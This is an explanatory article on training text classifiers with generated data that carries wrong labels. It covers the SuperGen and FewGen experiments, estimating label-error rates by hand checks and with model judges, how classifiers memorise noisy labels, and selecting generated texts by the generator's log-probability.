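# Training classifiers on generated data with wrong labels: filtering, label smoothing and temporal ensembling

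## The setting: a classifier, a generator and a few real examples

Text classification means assigning a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "follows the rules" or "breaks the rules" for a company chatbot's reply. A program that does this is a classifier, and most classifiers learn from examples labelled by hand. Hand-labelling is slow and expensive, but a large language model can write the examples instead. For instance, someone asks the model for a negative film review and adds the result to the training set with the label "negative".

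The model that writes the texts is the generator, and the texts with their labels are generated data. Nobody has read the reviews, and some of those labelled negative are not negative. A classifier trained on them in the ordinary way also learns from the wrong labels. Researchers have several ways to reduce this effect, most of which they apply while training the classifier. Often they also have a few real examples labelled by people, perhaps 16 for each label.

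### Fine-tuning, probabilities and loss

The classifier usually begins as a pretrained language model of modest size. BERT and RoBERTa, the best-known families, have up to a few hundred million parameters, and their pretraining consisted largely of filling in missing words in a great deal of ordinary text. Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task, changing the model's weights slightly at each step. The usual arrangement, which Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, still use to study generated data, puts a linear layer on top of the pretrained model. That layer produces one score $s_j$ for each label $j$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

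$$p_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

If a film review gets a score of 2 for positive and 0 for negative, softmax gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

Training needs a target to compare these with. The standard target is a one-hot label $q$, a list with a 1 for the given label (the label attached to the example, right or wrong) and a 0 for every other. The cross-entropy loss measures how far the prediction is from the target:

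$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_j q_j \log p_j$$

With a one-hot target, every term but one is zero, and the loss is $-\log$ of the probability the classifier assigned to the given label. In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the review is labeled "positive" and 2.13 if it is wrongly labeled "negative".

Each training step changes the weights to lower the loss, and the slope of the loss with respect to each score is $p_j - q_j$. The size of this slope is 0.12 for the correctly labelled review and 0.88 for the mislabelled one. The formula treats every label as certain, so when the classifier is already right, a wrong label pushes on its scores about seven times as hard as a right label would.

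The new linear layer is hard to train with only 16 examples per label because its weights start out random. Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the same loss but needs no new layer. It puts the review into a template such as "[review] It was ___" and uses the probabilities that the pretrained model gives to "great" and "terrible" in the blank as the probabilities of the two labels.

### Asking a generator for a label

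A generator writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far, so the opening influences the rest. *Generating Training Data with Language Models* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a method called SuperGen that used very short openings. The prompt was "Rating: 1.0" for a negative film review and "Rating: 5.0" for a positive one. The generator, a model named CTRL, had been pretrained on text with such rating lines as control codes. SuperGen also started every review with words like "The film" or "This movie" to keep it about films.

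Many tasks concern the relation between two sentences, and for these the prompt is a connecting phrase. Meng and colleagues took a first sentence from Wikipedia and had CTRL generate the second. After "In other words," they expected a restatement, which the first sentence entails. After "Furthermore," they expected something new that the first sentence neither supports nor rules out. For a contradiction, they put "There is a rumor that" before the first sentence and "However, the truth is:" after it. The same method works on questions. Given a question about the most wear-resistant steels, CTRL generated a question about the most durable steels after "In other words" and one about how to clean them after "Furthermore".

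Prompting a language model for ungrammatical sentences is harder, because it was trained mostly on grammatical ones. To generate both kinds, SuperGen used no prompt and varied the sampling temperature, a number that sharpens or flattens the distribution the generator samples from. At a temperature of 0.1 the generator nearly always picks the most likely token, so the sentence is usually grammatical, while at 10 the choice is close to random.

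The phrases do not always produce a sentence that fits the intended label. One Wikipedia sentence listed four actors in the cast of a play. After "In other words," CTRL generated the claim that the cast included many people who were not in the original Broadway cast. This may be true, but it does not follow from the list. The pair still went into the data as "entailment", although the correct label was "neutral".

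### Wrong labels, wrong domain, too little variety

Label noise refers to given labels that do not match the true class of the text. The term comes from work on human annotation, mostly of images. In their survey of that work, *Noisy Label Processing for Classification*, Li and Zhu (2024) write $y$ for an example's observed label and $y^*$ for its true label, and call the example noisy when the two differ. They distinguish label noise from faults in the input, such as missing values, which they consider usually less harmful.

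The pattern of label errors matters as well as their number. With symmetric noise, every wrong class is equally likely, whatever the example looks like. Researchers often test their methods on symmetric noise because they can simulate it with a line of code. With instance-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label varies with the example, and borderline examples are mislabeled more often. Generators' errors look instance-dependent. The sentence about the Broadway cast was meant to be entailment but came out neutral, the nearest class. In the three failures that Meng and colleagues printed for this task, no text meant as entailment came out as contradiction, or the reverse. Three cases are weak evidence, but it would be odd if a generator asked for a restatement produced the exact opposite as often as a near miss.

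Generated data can make a poor training set even when every label is correct. One reason is that the texts resemble the generator's pretraining data more than the texts the classifier will have to classify. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes this problem for a classifier that moderates chatbot traffic. Generated user requests tend to be grammatical, uniform and overly explicit, and a classifier trained on them learns the generator's style instead of the safety policy. The paper's remedy was to condition each generated request on the style of a realistic one.

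Low diversity is a separate problem. A generator given the same prompt a thousand times returns many versions of a few typical answers. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) compared equal numbers of generated and human-labelled examples. Up to about 100 examples, the two trained a classifier about equally well. Beyond that, adding human-labelled examples kept improving the classifier, while the gains from generated ones levelled off. With the largest training sets, the gap reached 10 percentage points in languages with little or moderate amounts of online text. The researchers attributed this to the lower diversity of the generated examples, though they had made no special effort to get varied texts.

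*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) treats wrong labels and low diversity as separate problems that need separate remedies, which seems right. Deleting every mislabelled text from a set does not make the remaining ones more varied or more like real traffic. The distinction is less clear during training, because some measures that protect against wrong labels also discourage the classifier from fitting the generated texts too closely. Meng and colleagues adopted label smoothing and temporal ensembling for both reasons, so a gain from either technique does not by itself show that wrong labels were the problem.

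### SuperGen and FewGen

Two experiments from the same group at the University of Illinois combine most of the known measures. They are old by the standards of the field, and their generator is much smaller than current ones, but they remain useful because both papers report the effect of removing each component in turn.

SuperGen used no real examples. Its generator, CTRL, has 1.6 billion parameters and produced 25,000 texts per label for most tasks. Meng and colleagues kept 6,000 texts per task, or 3,000 per label for tasks with two labels and 2,000 for tasks with three. They fine-tuned COCO-LM, a classifier with 367 million parameters, on these texts with five random seeds (starting numbers that determine the random choices in training). Because they had no real examples for tuning the settings, they used nearly the same settings for every task.

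A year later, *Tuning Language Models as Training Data Generators for Augmentation-Enhanced Few-Shot Learning* (Meng, Michalski and colleagues, 2023) presented FewGen, which had 16 real examples per label for training and another 16 for development (choosing settings). It used the training examples twice, first to tune CTRL. For each label, the method learned a short sequence of extra vectors, placed before the text at each layer, and left CTRL's own weights unchanged. The tuning gave more weight to words that distinguish the labels. For example, "A movie where the ending feels like a cop-out" becomes praise if its last word changes to "revelation", while "a movie" fits either label and gives the generator little information about the difference. The tuned CTRL then wrote 5,000 texts per label. Even so, between 7 and 40 per cent of the texts did not fit their labels, depending on the task.

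The classifier was RoBERTa-large, with 356 million parameters, trained first on the real examples and then on the generated ones. Meng and colleagues repeated everything with five different draws of the real examples, so the spread in FewGen's results, unlike the spread in SuperGen's, includes variation from which 16 examples were drawn.

Both experiments tested classifiers on human-labelled data from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tasks. The table lists the seven tasks and the scores. "Real examples only" is fine-tuning RoBERTa-large with LM-BFF, an earlier prompt-based method, on 16 examples per label, with 16 more for development. "Full supervision" is fine-tuning on the whole human-labelled training set.

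| Task | What the classifier decides | Real examples only | SuperGen | FewGen | Full supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is a film review positive or negative? | 92.7 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 95.0 |
| MNLI | Does one sentence entail another, contradict it, or neither? | 68.3 / 70.5 | 72.3 / 73.8 | 75.7 / 77.1 | 89.8 / 89.5 |
| QNLI | Does a sentence contain the answer to a question? | 64.5 | 73.3 | 76.3 | 93.3 |
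| RTE | Does one sentence entail another, yes or no? | 69.1 | 65.3 | 71.2 | 80.9 |
| QQP | Do two questions from the website Quora mean the same? | 65.5 | 66.1 | 71.5 | 81.7 |
| MRPC | Do two sentences mean the same? | 74.5 | 82.2 | 81.1 | 91.4 |
| CoLA | Is a sentence grammatically acceptable? | 9.3 | 32.7 | 40.0 | 62.6 |
| Average | | 63.6 | 69.4 | 72.8 | 84.9 |

MNLI has two test sets, one from the same kinds of sources as its training data and one from other kinds. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for QQP, MRPC and CoLA. QQP and MRPC use the F1 score, which combines the share of the classifier's "same meaning" answers that are right with the share of pairs with the same meaning that it finds. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for random guessing and 100 for perfect predictions.

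With very few real examples, adding generated data raises the average by 6 to 9 points, which closes less than half of the gap to full supervision. Both gains overstate the benefit of the generated data.

SuperGen used COCO-LM as its classifier, while the baseline average of 63.6 comes from RoBERTa-large. When Meng and colleagues put RoBERTa-large into SuperGen, its score on the first MNLI test set fell from 72.3 to 69.0, barely above the 68.3 that RoBERTa-large reaches from real examples alone. That is still a good result for a method that saw no real examples. FewGen uses the same classifier as its baseline, but on CoLA it switched from prompt-based to standard fine-tuning. Standard fine-tuning on the real examples alone already scores 33.9 on CoLA, against 9.3 for prompt-based fine-tuning. Using 33.9 in the baseline raises its average to 67.1 and cuts FewGen's lead from 9.2 points to 5.7,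 which is probably the fairer figure for what tuning a generator and training on its output added.

### The procedure, step by step

Put in order, and with the checks that a careful user would add, the whole procedure runs like this:

1. Prompt the generator for texts of each label, preferably several times as many as the training set needs.
2. Estimate from a sample how many of the given labels are wrong.
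3. Select the texts most likely to fit their labels, which in SuperGen meant those with the highest average log-probability per token under the generator.
4. If there are real examples, fine-tune the classifier on them before it sees any generated data.
5. Continue on the generated data with label smoothing, which moves a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the target probability from the given label to a uniform spread over all labels.
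6. Keep an averaged prediction $\bar{z}$ for every example, a moving average of what the classifier has predicted for it so far, and add a loss term that holds the current prediction close to it (temporal ensembling).
7. Each time the averages are updated, train only on the examples whose averaged prediction gives the given label more than a threshold $\delta$.
8. Test the classifier on real examples, and rerun the training with one component removed at a time (an ablation) to see what each contributed.

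SuperGen's main experiment had no real examples for the fourth step. FewGen tuned its generator on the real examples and did not rank the texts afterwards.

### Who does this now

Generators have improved enormously since CTRL, and a strong language model can now label each text directly, so the main reasons to use a small classifier are cost, speed and privacy. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared the two approaches at January 2026 prices. On SST-2, a fine-tuned BERT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with some examples in its prompt both got 94.5 per cent right. A million requests cost about 8 dollars with BERT and 600 with Claude, and the median response time was 0.15 seconds for BERT and 1.1 for Claude. On longer film reviews, Claude got 96.5 per cent right and the best small model 94.8. Stronger language models have appeared since and might well be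 more accurate in a rerun. The small classifiers were also trained on tens of thousands of human labels, so the comparison shows why someone would want such a classifier, but not whether generated data can produce one.

The demand is clearest in moderation, because a moderation model must check every message and every check adds delay. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a compact moderation model that relies on generated data mainly for refusals and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a chatbot out of its rules, and reports response time among its results. Mazza and Levi went further and trained small models for particular company rules on generated data alone. One rule covered what a customer-service bot should do when a user repeats the same message three times. On human-curated dialogues, GPT-4.1-nano judged compliance correctly in 52 per cent of cases before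 this training and 96 per cent after it, while the much larger GPT-4.1 reached 90 per cent and GPT-5-mini 94. The test had 158 dialogues, which is too few for a two-point difference to mean much but enough for the rise from 52 per cent to be meaningful.

Hospitals have a different reason, which is that privacy law keeps patients' notes in-house. *Measuring the gap*, a study of software that strips identifying details from medical records, reports that many hospitals with limited computing power depend on small models they can train and run on their own machines. Generated notes contain no real patients. In *Large Language Model–Generated Synthetic Data for Parole and Probation Detection*, Mitra, Druhl and colleagues (2026) used such notes to build a detector of patients on parole or probation. Clinicians rarely mention this status, and experts must otherwise search for it by hand.

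Generated data can also help in languages with little labelled data. Pecher and colleagues had a Llama model with 70 billion parameters write up to 200 texts per label in 11 languages, then fine-tuned a much smaller multilingual model on them. In the languages with the least data, the small model scored 13 points higher on average than the Llama model used directly as a classifier. In English and German it scored 5 to 6 points higher, but on sentiment in those two languages it scored 5 points lower.

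Labels from better generators still can't be trusted by default, partly because people now ask for harder texts. Mazza and Levi request borderline cases because those teach a classifier the most, but they are also cases where a generator is likely to write a text that doesn't match its label. Mazza and Levi add a text to the training set only after a panel of language-model judges has debated it and agreed. Pecher and colleagues had the generator review its own output and then read part of it themselves.

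## Measuring the wrong labels and the damage they do

How much protection a classifier needs depends on how many of its labels are wrong and which ones. Reading generated examples for an afternoon gives a usable estimate of the number. The pattern of the errors is harder to measure, and it can determine whether the classifier learns the task at all.

### Checking a sample by hand

The simplest method is to draw some generated texts at random, hide their given labels and have someone label them again. Suppose the person does this for 200 texts and disagrees with the given label on 30. The estimated error rate is $\hat{e} = 30/200$, or 15 per cent, and the usual approximate 95 per cent confidence interval is

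$$\hat{e} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{e}(1-\hat{e})}{n}} = 0.15 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200}} \approx 0.15 \pm 0.05$$

The true rate is therefore probably between 10 and 20 per cent. That is precise enough to tell a fairly clean data set from a bad one, but not to tell whether a new prompt has cut the errors from 15 per cent to 12. The width of the range shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes 800 texts. If the person finds no errors in 200 texts, the rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent (a rule of thumb for this upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size).

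Much smaller samples give only a rough estimate of the error rate. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) reports a check of 40 generated training answers, of which 11 (27.5 per cent, with an interval from 16 to 43) contained a clearly false claim. A language model did the checking and no human reviewed its verdicts, so the interval doesn't account for the model's own mistakes.

*SynthAVE* (2026) describes generated labels for product data in online shops and includes a hand check. An expert reviewed 400 labels on which the generating pipeline agreed with the majority of a panel of judge models. The expert overturned 12 and was unsure about 6, so the error rate is 3.0 per cent if the unsure cases count as right and 4.5 per cent if they count as wrong. The sample left out every label on which the pipeline and the majority differed, so the rate for the whole data set is presumably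 higher. The expert overturned 5.0 per cent of the "unknown" labels, 2.2 per cent of the "correct" ones and none of the 58 "incorrect" ones. Finding no errors in 58 labels is still compatible with a true error rate of about 5 per cent, so anyone who cares about a particular label should draw a large enough sample of it.

### Using a model as the judge

A model can check every text, which no human will do. For FewGen, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large for each task on the full human-labelled training set and counted how often its prediction matched the given label. They did this for texts from their own tuned generator and for texts from one tuned in the ordinary way, without extra weight on the words that distinguish the labels. The table also gives the score of the classifier trained on each set.

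| Task | Labels judged right, ordinary tuning (%) | Labels judged right, FewGen (%) | Classifier score, ordinary tuning | Classifier score, FewGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 92.5 | 93.1 |
| MRPC | 87.6 | 90.5 | 80.8 | 81.1 |
| QQP | 87.5 | 89.5 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| RTE | 82.9 | 83.4 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| MNLI (first test set) | 69.4 | 72.3 | 74.9 | 75.7 |
| CoLA | 59.1 | 60.7 | 37.8 | 40.0 |
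| QNLI | 57.0 | 60.1 | 75.0 | 76.3 |

Random labels would be correct half the time on every task except MNLI, where they would be correct a third of the time. The labels for QNLI and CoLA were therefore not much better than coin flips, while those for SST-2 were nearly all correct. On average, FewGen's tuning made about 2 per cent more of the labels correct and raised the classifier's score by about 1 point. The gains appear on all seven tasks, but each is smaller than the spread between different draws of the real examples, and the tuning also made the texts more like the real ones in other ways.

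The judge makes mistakes too. Meng and colleagues justified their choice by noting that fully supervised RoBERTa-large models match or beat the human baselines on GLUE, but that is a statement about real texts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what a judge's errors do to the result. Let $\theta$ be the true share of right labels, $q_1$ the probability that the judge accepts a right label (its sensitivity) and $q_0$ the probability that it rejects a wrong one (its specificity). The share of labels that the judge accepts is then, on average,

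$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In their worked example, $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.7$. With this judge, a data set in which 60 per cent of the labels are right appears to have 66 per cent right, and one with 90 per cent right appears to have 84 per cent. The raw figure is too high when fewer than 75 per cent of the labels are right and too low when more than 75 per cent are.

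The formula changes FewGen's figures. RoBERTa-large, the judge, labels 95.0 per cent of real SST-2 reviews correctly. If it does equally well on generated reviews, the corrected share of right labels is 98 per cent instead of 93.2, and most of the apparent errors were the judge's. For QNLI, where the judge scores 93.3 per cent, the correction only raises the share from 60.1 to 61.7 per cent. For RTE it gives 104 per cent, which is impossible, because the judge agreed with 83.4 per cent of the generated labels but gets only 80.9 per cent of real pairs right. RTE's test set is very small, so this could be chance. The judge may also find generated pairs easier than real ones, or share some of the generator's mistakes. A judge's error rates on real data are a poor substitute for its error rates on generated texts, and measuring those requires some hand-labelled generated texts.

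With the judge from the worked case and a raw figure of 30 per cent, Lee and colleagues need about 200 hand-labelled examples for an interval narrower than 10 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply when the denominator is small, which happens when the judge is barely better than chance.

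Current judges can be much better than that. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. It correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968.

Even so, a judge this good adds less than one might expect. In a large data set where 85 per cent of the labels are right, 200 hand labels alone estimate that share to within about ±5 points. Using the same 200 texts to estimate the judge's error rates, and then correcting its verdicts on the whole set, also gives about ±5 points, because uncertainty about the judge replaces uncertainty about the sample. PPI++, an alternative that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also covers, starts from the hand-labelled average and adjusts it for the difference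 between the judge's acceptance rates on the whole set and on the hand-labelled sample. Here it narrows the interval to about ±3.6 points. Lee and colleagues prefer the older correction because it remains unbiased when the hand-labelled examples come from a different mix than the data under test. A hand-labelled sample drawn at random from the generated data avoids that problem, so PPI++ seems the better choice there.

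### Errors between neighbouring classes

An error rate leaves open which texts carry the wrong labels. Yang Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, describes the pattern with a table of probabilities for each text $x$. In the notation used for label noise above, where $y^*$ is the true label and $y$ the given one, its entries are

$$T_{k,k'}(x) = P(y = k' \mid y^* = k,\ x)$$

Symmetric and asymmetric noise each have one table for all texts, but in asymmetric noise some confusions are more common than others. Instance-dependent noise has a different table for each text.

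SuperGen's errors are instance-dependent, meaning that how likely a label is to be wrong depends on the sentence. The opening "In other words," failed on the list of actors in a play but worked on a sentence about when a character and its casting were announced, where CTRL repeated the second half. A bare list contains little to restate, so the generator is likely to add something, which usually changes the correct label from entailment to neutral.

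The errors are also between neighbouring classes. In the SuperGen and FewGen papers, Meng and colleagues printed six generated MNLI pairs with wrong labels (three came from generators tuned with objectives they later rejected). Five were meant as entailment or contradiction but were in fact neutral. The sixth was meant as neutral but was a contradiction. If every wrong class were equally likely, all five would be neutral about once in 32 tries. The researchers chose which examples to print, so these pairs illustrate the pattern but don't test it.

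A larger sample gave a similar result. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) describes statements that a language model generated for eight classes of answer correctness, using separate instructions for each class. Human annotators labelled 1,638 of them. Cohen's kappa between the human labels and the intended classes was 0.779, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.825 and 0.879 under two weightings that penalise near misses less than distant ones, so many of the disagreements were near misses. Only one person labelled each statement, so some of the disagreements may be human errors, which would probably also fall between neighbouring classes.

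### Label accuracy with current generators

Newer generators follow instructions far better than CTRL did, but people also ask them for more. In *Label-Consistent Data Generation for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis Using LLM Agents*, Monfared, Flek and Karimi (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, write sentences for restaurant reviews. Each sentence had to express a given sentiment about a given aspect, such as the soup. With plain prompting, 72.9 per cent of 1,800 sentences expressed the intended sentiment. When the same model also checked each sentence and rejected the failures, the figure rose to 80.4 per cent. When a judge had to identify both the aspect and the sentiment, its answers matched the intended labels for only 18.3 per cent of sentences with plain prompting and 33.9 per cent with checking.

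The judge was a fine-tuned model that scores about 88 on real sentences in the sentiment task, so the generated labels may be somewhat better than these figures suggest. Monfared and colleagues also trained a small model, T5-Base, on each set. On sentiment, it scored 80.5 with the plain data, 81.7 with the checked data and 86.7 with an equal amount of human-labelled data. Raising label accuracy by seven points therefore improved performance by only 1.2 points, leaving a gap of five. Wrong labels may explain part of that gap, but Monfared and colleagues attribute much of it to the generated texts, which contain less sarcasm, idiom and indirect criticism than real reviews.

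Language models do better when they label existing text for a clear-cut question. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model labelled answers to questions as correct or incorrect and could compare them with a reference answer. Human annotators agreed with its labels on 97.5 per cent of 3,212 samples. SynthAVE's 3 per cent also concerns labels that a majority of judge models had already confirmed. But when a generator has to write new text for a subtle class, an error rate of 20 per cent or more is still plausible in 2026.

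### Early learning and memorisation

Much of the damage from wrong labels arises because the slope of the loss with respect to each score is the prediction minus the label. Suppose a classifier trains on 1,000 film reviews, 800 labelled correctly and 200 incorrectly. At the start it gives each class a probability of about 0.5, so every review pushes on the scores with a strength of about 0.5. The correctly labelled reviews push towards the true classes with a total strength of about 400, and the mislabelled ones push the other way with about 100, so the classifier learns the task.

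As the classifier improves, the correctly labelled reviews push less. Once it gives the true class a probability of 0.8, each correct review pushes with 0.2 and each mislabelled one with 0.8, and the two groups balance at 160 each. A classifier that could only learn general rules would stop there, choosing the right class nearly every time but giving it a probability of only about 0.8. A model with hundreds of millions of weights can also use details peculiar to one review, such as an actor's name. With these it can raise its predictions for the correct reviews to 0.98, say, which reduces their total push to 16, while the mislabelled ones still push with about 160. From then on, training mostly consists of memorising the wrong labels one by one.

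Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020), in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, proved that this happens even in a linear model. Their two classes are Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions, centred at $v$ and $-v$, where $v$ has length 1 and both clusters have variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Each of the $n$ training points keeps its true label with probability $1-\Delta$ and otherwise gets a label drawn at random from the two, so a share $\Delta/2$ of the labels is wrong. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ minimises the cross-entropy.

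The theorem holds for any $\Delta$ between 0 and 1, provided that $\sigma$ is small enough for that $\Delta$ and that $d/n$ lies between $1-\Delta/2$ and 1. With a probability that approaches 1 as $n$ and $d$ grow, there is then a step $\tau$, at least of the order of $1/\eta$, such that:

- Before $\tau$, each update points largely in the direction that separates the true classes. At $\tau$, the classifier predicts the true class of the mislabelled points more often than it did at the start.
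- Between the start and $\tau$, the difference between prediction and label shrinks for correctly labelled points and grows for mislabelled ones.
- If training continues indefinitely, the classifier reproduces every wrong label.

The proof follows the film-review example. At first all points have similar weight in the gradient, so the correctly labelled majority dominates it. After the classifier has found the direction $v$, the gradient turns towards directions at right angles to $v$. There are nearly as many dimensions as points, so the classifier has enough of these directions to fit each wrong label separately.

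Liu and colleagues saw the same two stages in a real network. They trained ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 40 per cent of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled photographs. Later it predicted the wrong labels it had been given for most of them. Accuracy on test photographs was 87.0 per cent with 20 per cent noise, 81.9 with 40, 74.1 with 60 and 53.8 with 80. The paper's own regulariser, a relative of temporal ensembling, prevents the network from memorising the wrong labels.

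Fine-tuning a language model is short by comparison. SuperGen trains for 1,125 steps of 16 texts each, or three passes over its 6,000 texts, which leaves less time to memorise. But pretrained models go through similar stages. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites earlier work on BERT that found phases of fitting, settling and memorisation, in that order.

### When a classifier does better than its labels

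At 40 per cent noise, the CIFAR-10 network was far more accurate than the labels it learned from. FewGen's classifier was also more accurate than its generated labels, scoring 76.3 per cent on QNLI when about 60 per cent of those labels were correct. Some of that accuracy came from the real examples, which alone give 64.5 per cent, but the generated data added almost 12 points.

This is possible because a classifier learns from many similar texts. If each label is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, then the right label will be in the majority among 100 similar texts with probability about 0.97. A classifier that learns what these texts have in common will therefore usually learn the right answer, but it loses this benefit if it memorises each text individually.

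The argument fails when the errors follow a pattern. If a generator turns most lists into neutral additions and labels them "entailment", most text of that kind has the wrong label, and more of the same data only makes the classifier more confident in the wrong answer. Early learning doesn't prevent this, because the mistake is a general rule that the classifier picks up early.

Li, Mao and Matsui (2025), in *Noisy Label Refinement with Semantically Reliable Synthetic Images*, trained ordinary classifiers on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. They either spread the wrong labels evenly over all other classes or gave each class a single wrong label. At 30 per cent noise, the single wrong label did less harm, with 74.2 per cent accuracy against 66.5 for the even spread. At 60 per cent noise, the order reversed, and accuracy was 20.7 per cent with the single wrong label and 49.6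 with the even spread. If 60 per cent of the dogs are labelled "cat", then "cat" is the most common label for a dog, whereas "dog" remains the most common if the same errors are spread over 99 classes. Few generators get 60 per cent of their labels wrong overall, but a classifier will fail on any one kind of text that mostly carries the same wrong label.

Rare kinds of text can end up with mostly wrong labels even when the errors are independent. With a 40 per cent error rate and only three similar texts, the wrong label has the majority 35 per cent of the time. In Yang Liu's analysis, the harm from memorising wrong labels for an example that appears $l$ times among $n$ grows roughly with $l^2/n^2$ times its error rate, so frequent examples cause most of the harm. The standard corrections usually repair frequent examples, but Yang Liu proves for two corrections that they have a real chance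 of doing worse than plain memorisation on rare ones.

Errors on rare classes appear when language models assign the labels. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) studies BERT-type classifiers trained on real texts that a language model labelled, so unnatural writing cannot explain the results. On one task, sorting products from online shops, labels from a model with 3 billion parameters gave an accuracy of 66.1 per cent, compared with 96.3 per cent for human labels. On two other tasks, the classifiers failed systematically on rare classes, and their accuracy levelled off early as the training set grew. Systematic label errors would be expected to cause this plateau, because more examples cannot average them away.

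Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested directly whether a classifier can outperform a weaker one that supplies its labels. Their classifiers detect medical content in single tokens or whole documents. They trained a 13-million-parameter model on part of the data, had it label another part, and then used those labels to train a classifier built on a 224-million-parameter model. The larger classifier outperformed the smaller one on tokens but was consistently worse on documents, possibly because documents supply far fewer labels. Film reviews and chatbot messages are more like documents than tokens, so a classifier can't be relied on to correct its generator's mistakes unaided.

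### Two experiments with flipped labels

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* measured the damage from wrong labels in GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (500 million) and Llama-2 (7 billion). One of the tasks was to decide whether a Yelp review is positive or negative. The researchers flipped 20, 30 or 40 per cent of the training labels at random and tested every model on the same clean reviews. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

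| Model | No flipped labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

Flipping 20 per cent of the labels lowered scores by 1 to 4 points, and flipping 40 per cent lowered them by 9 to 37. Typing errors and grammatical mistakes in the reviews, at the same three rates, changed the scores by no more than half a point, so for this task correct labels matter much more than clean prose. With 40 per cent of labels flipped at random, most labels are still right, and Llama-2 reached 85.1 from such data, so missing information alone cannot explain Qwen2's fall to 57.7. Memorisation is a more likely cause. Llama-2 scored higher with 30 per cent of labels flipped than with clean labels, which is probably not a real effect. The researchers repeated the Llama-2 sentiment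 training with other random seeds only at 40 per cent, so differences of a few points elsewhere in the table may also be chance.

The flips in this experiment were random, so the results are probably optimistic for generated data. The same paper cites a study in which BERT performed well with artificial noise but lost substantial accuracy with realistic, instance-dependent noise.

Rathi and Radford flipped labels after the classifier had finished training. They used their medical classifier to filter the pretraining data of other language models so that those models would learn little about medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The classifier already mislabelled 11 per cent of tokens. To imitate a worse one, they flipped its outputs with probability $r$, which gives a total error rate of $0.11 + 0.78r$, and then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered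 text.

Here a slightly higher error rate made the filter much less effective, and at high error rates further flips changed little. That is the reverse of the Yelp results, where the first 20 per cent of flips did little damage. While a classifier trains, the correct labels of similar texts can make up for a wrong one. But when a finished filter misses a medical passage, the passage goes into the language model's training data, and the model may need only a few such passages to learn from them. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier could still make a useful filter if they set its threshold to remove far more text, though this removed harmless text as well.

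## Selecting generated examples before training

Removing wrongly labelled examples before training prevents the classifier from memorising their labels. Because text is easy to generate, the usual approach is to generate far more examples than training needs and discard those with doubtful labels. The difficulty is finding them without reading everything. One signal is the probability the generator assigned to each token it wrote. Another is a separate model's assessment of the finished text and its label.

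### Ranking by the generator's own probability

SuperGen kept the texts that its generator considered most probable given the prompt for their label. Write $w_y$ for the prompt and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the tokens of the text. The probability of the whole text is the product of the token probabilities, and since each of these is below 1, the product shrinks with every added token and favours short texts. Meng and colleagues therefore ranked by the average log-probability per token:

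$$r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid w_y, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Suppose one review has 4 tokens with a probability of 0.3 each, and another has 12 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The products are 0.0081 and 0.00024, so the short review would rank far ahead, although the generator gave each of its tokens a lower probability. The average log probabilities are −1.20 and −0.69, which puts the long review first.

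SuperGen kept only 8 per cent of its MNLI texts and 12 per cent of its film reviews. To measure the benefit of this selection, Meng and colleagues retrained the classifier on the same number of randomly chosen texts. The average score over the seven tasks fell from 69.4 to 65.1, and the score on the first MNLI test set fell from 72.3 to 63.7. The score fell by 9.4 points on QNLI, but by only 1.5 on SST-2 and 0.6 on MRPC. Judging by FewGen's label errors on the same tasks, ranking helped most where many labels were probably wrong. CoLA was an exception, since ranking raised the score there by only 2.2 points, less than the spread between random seeds.

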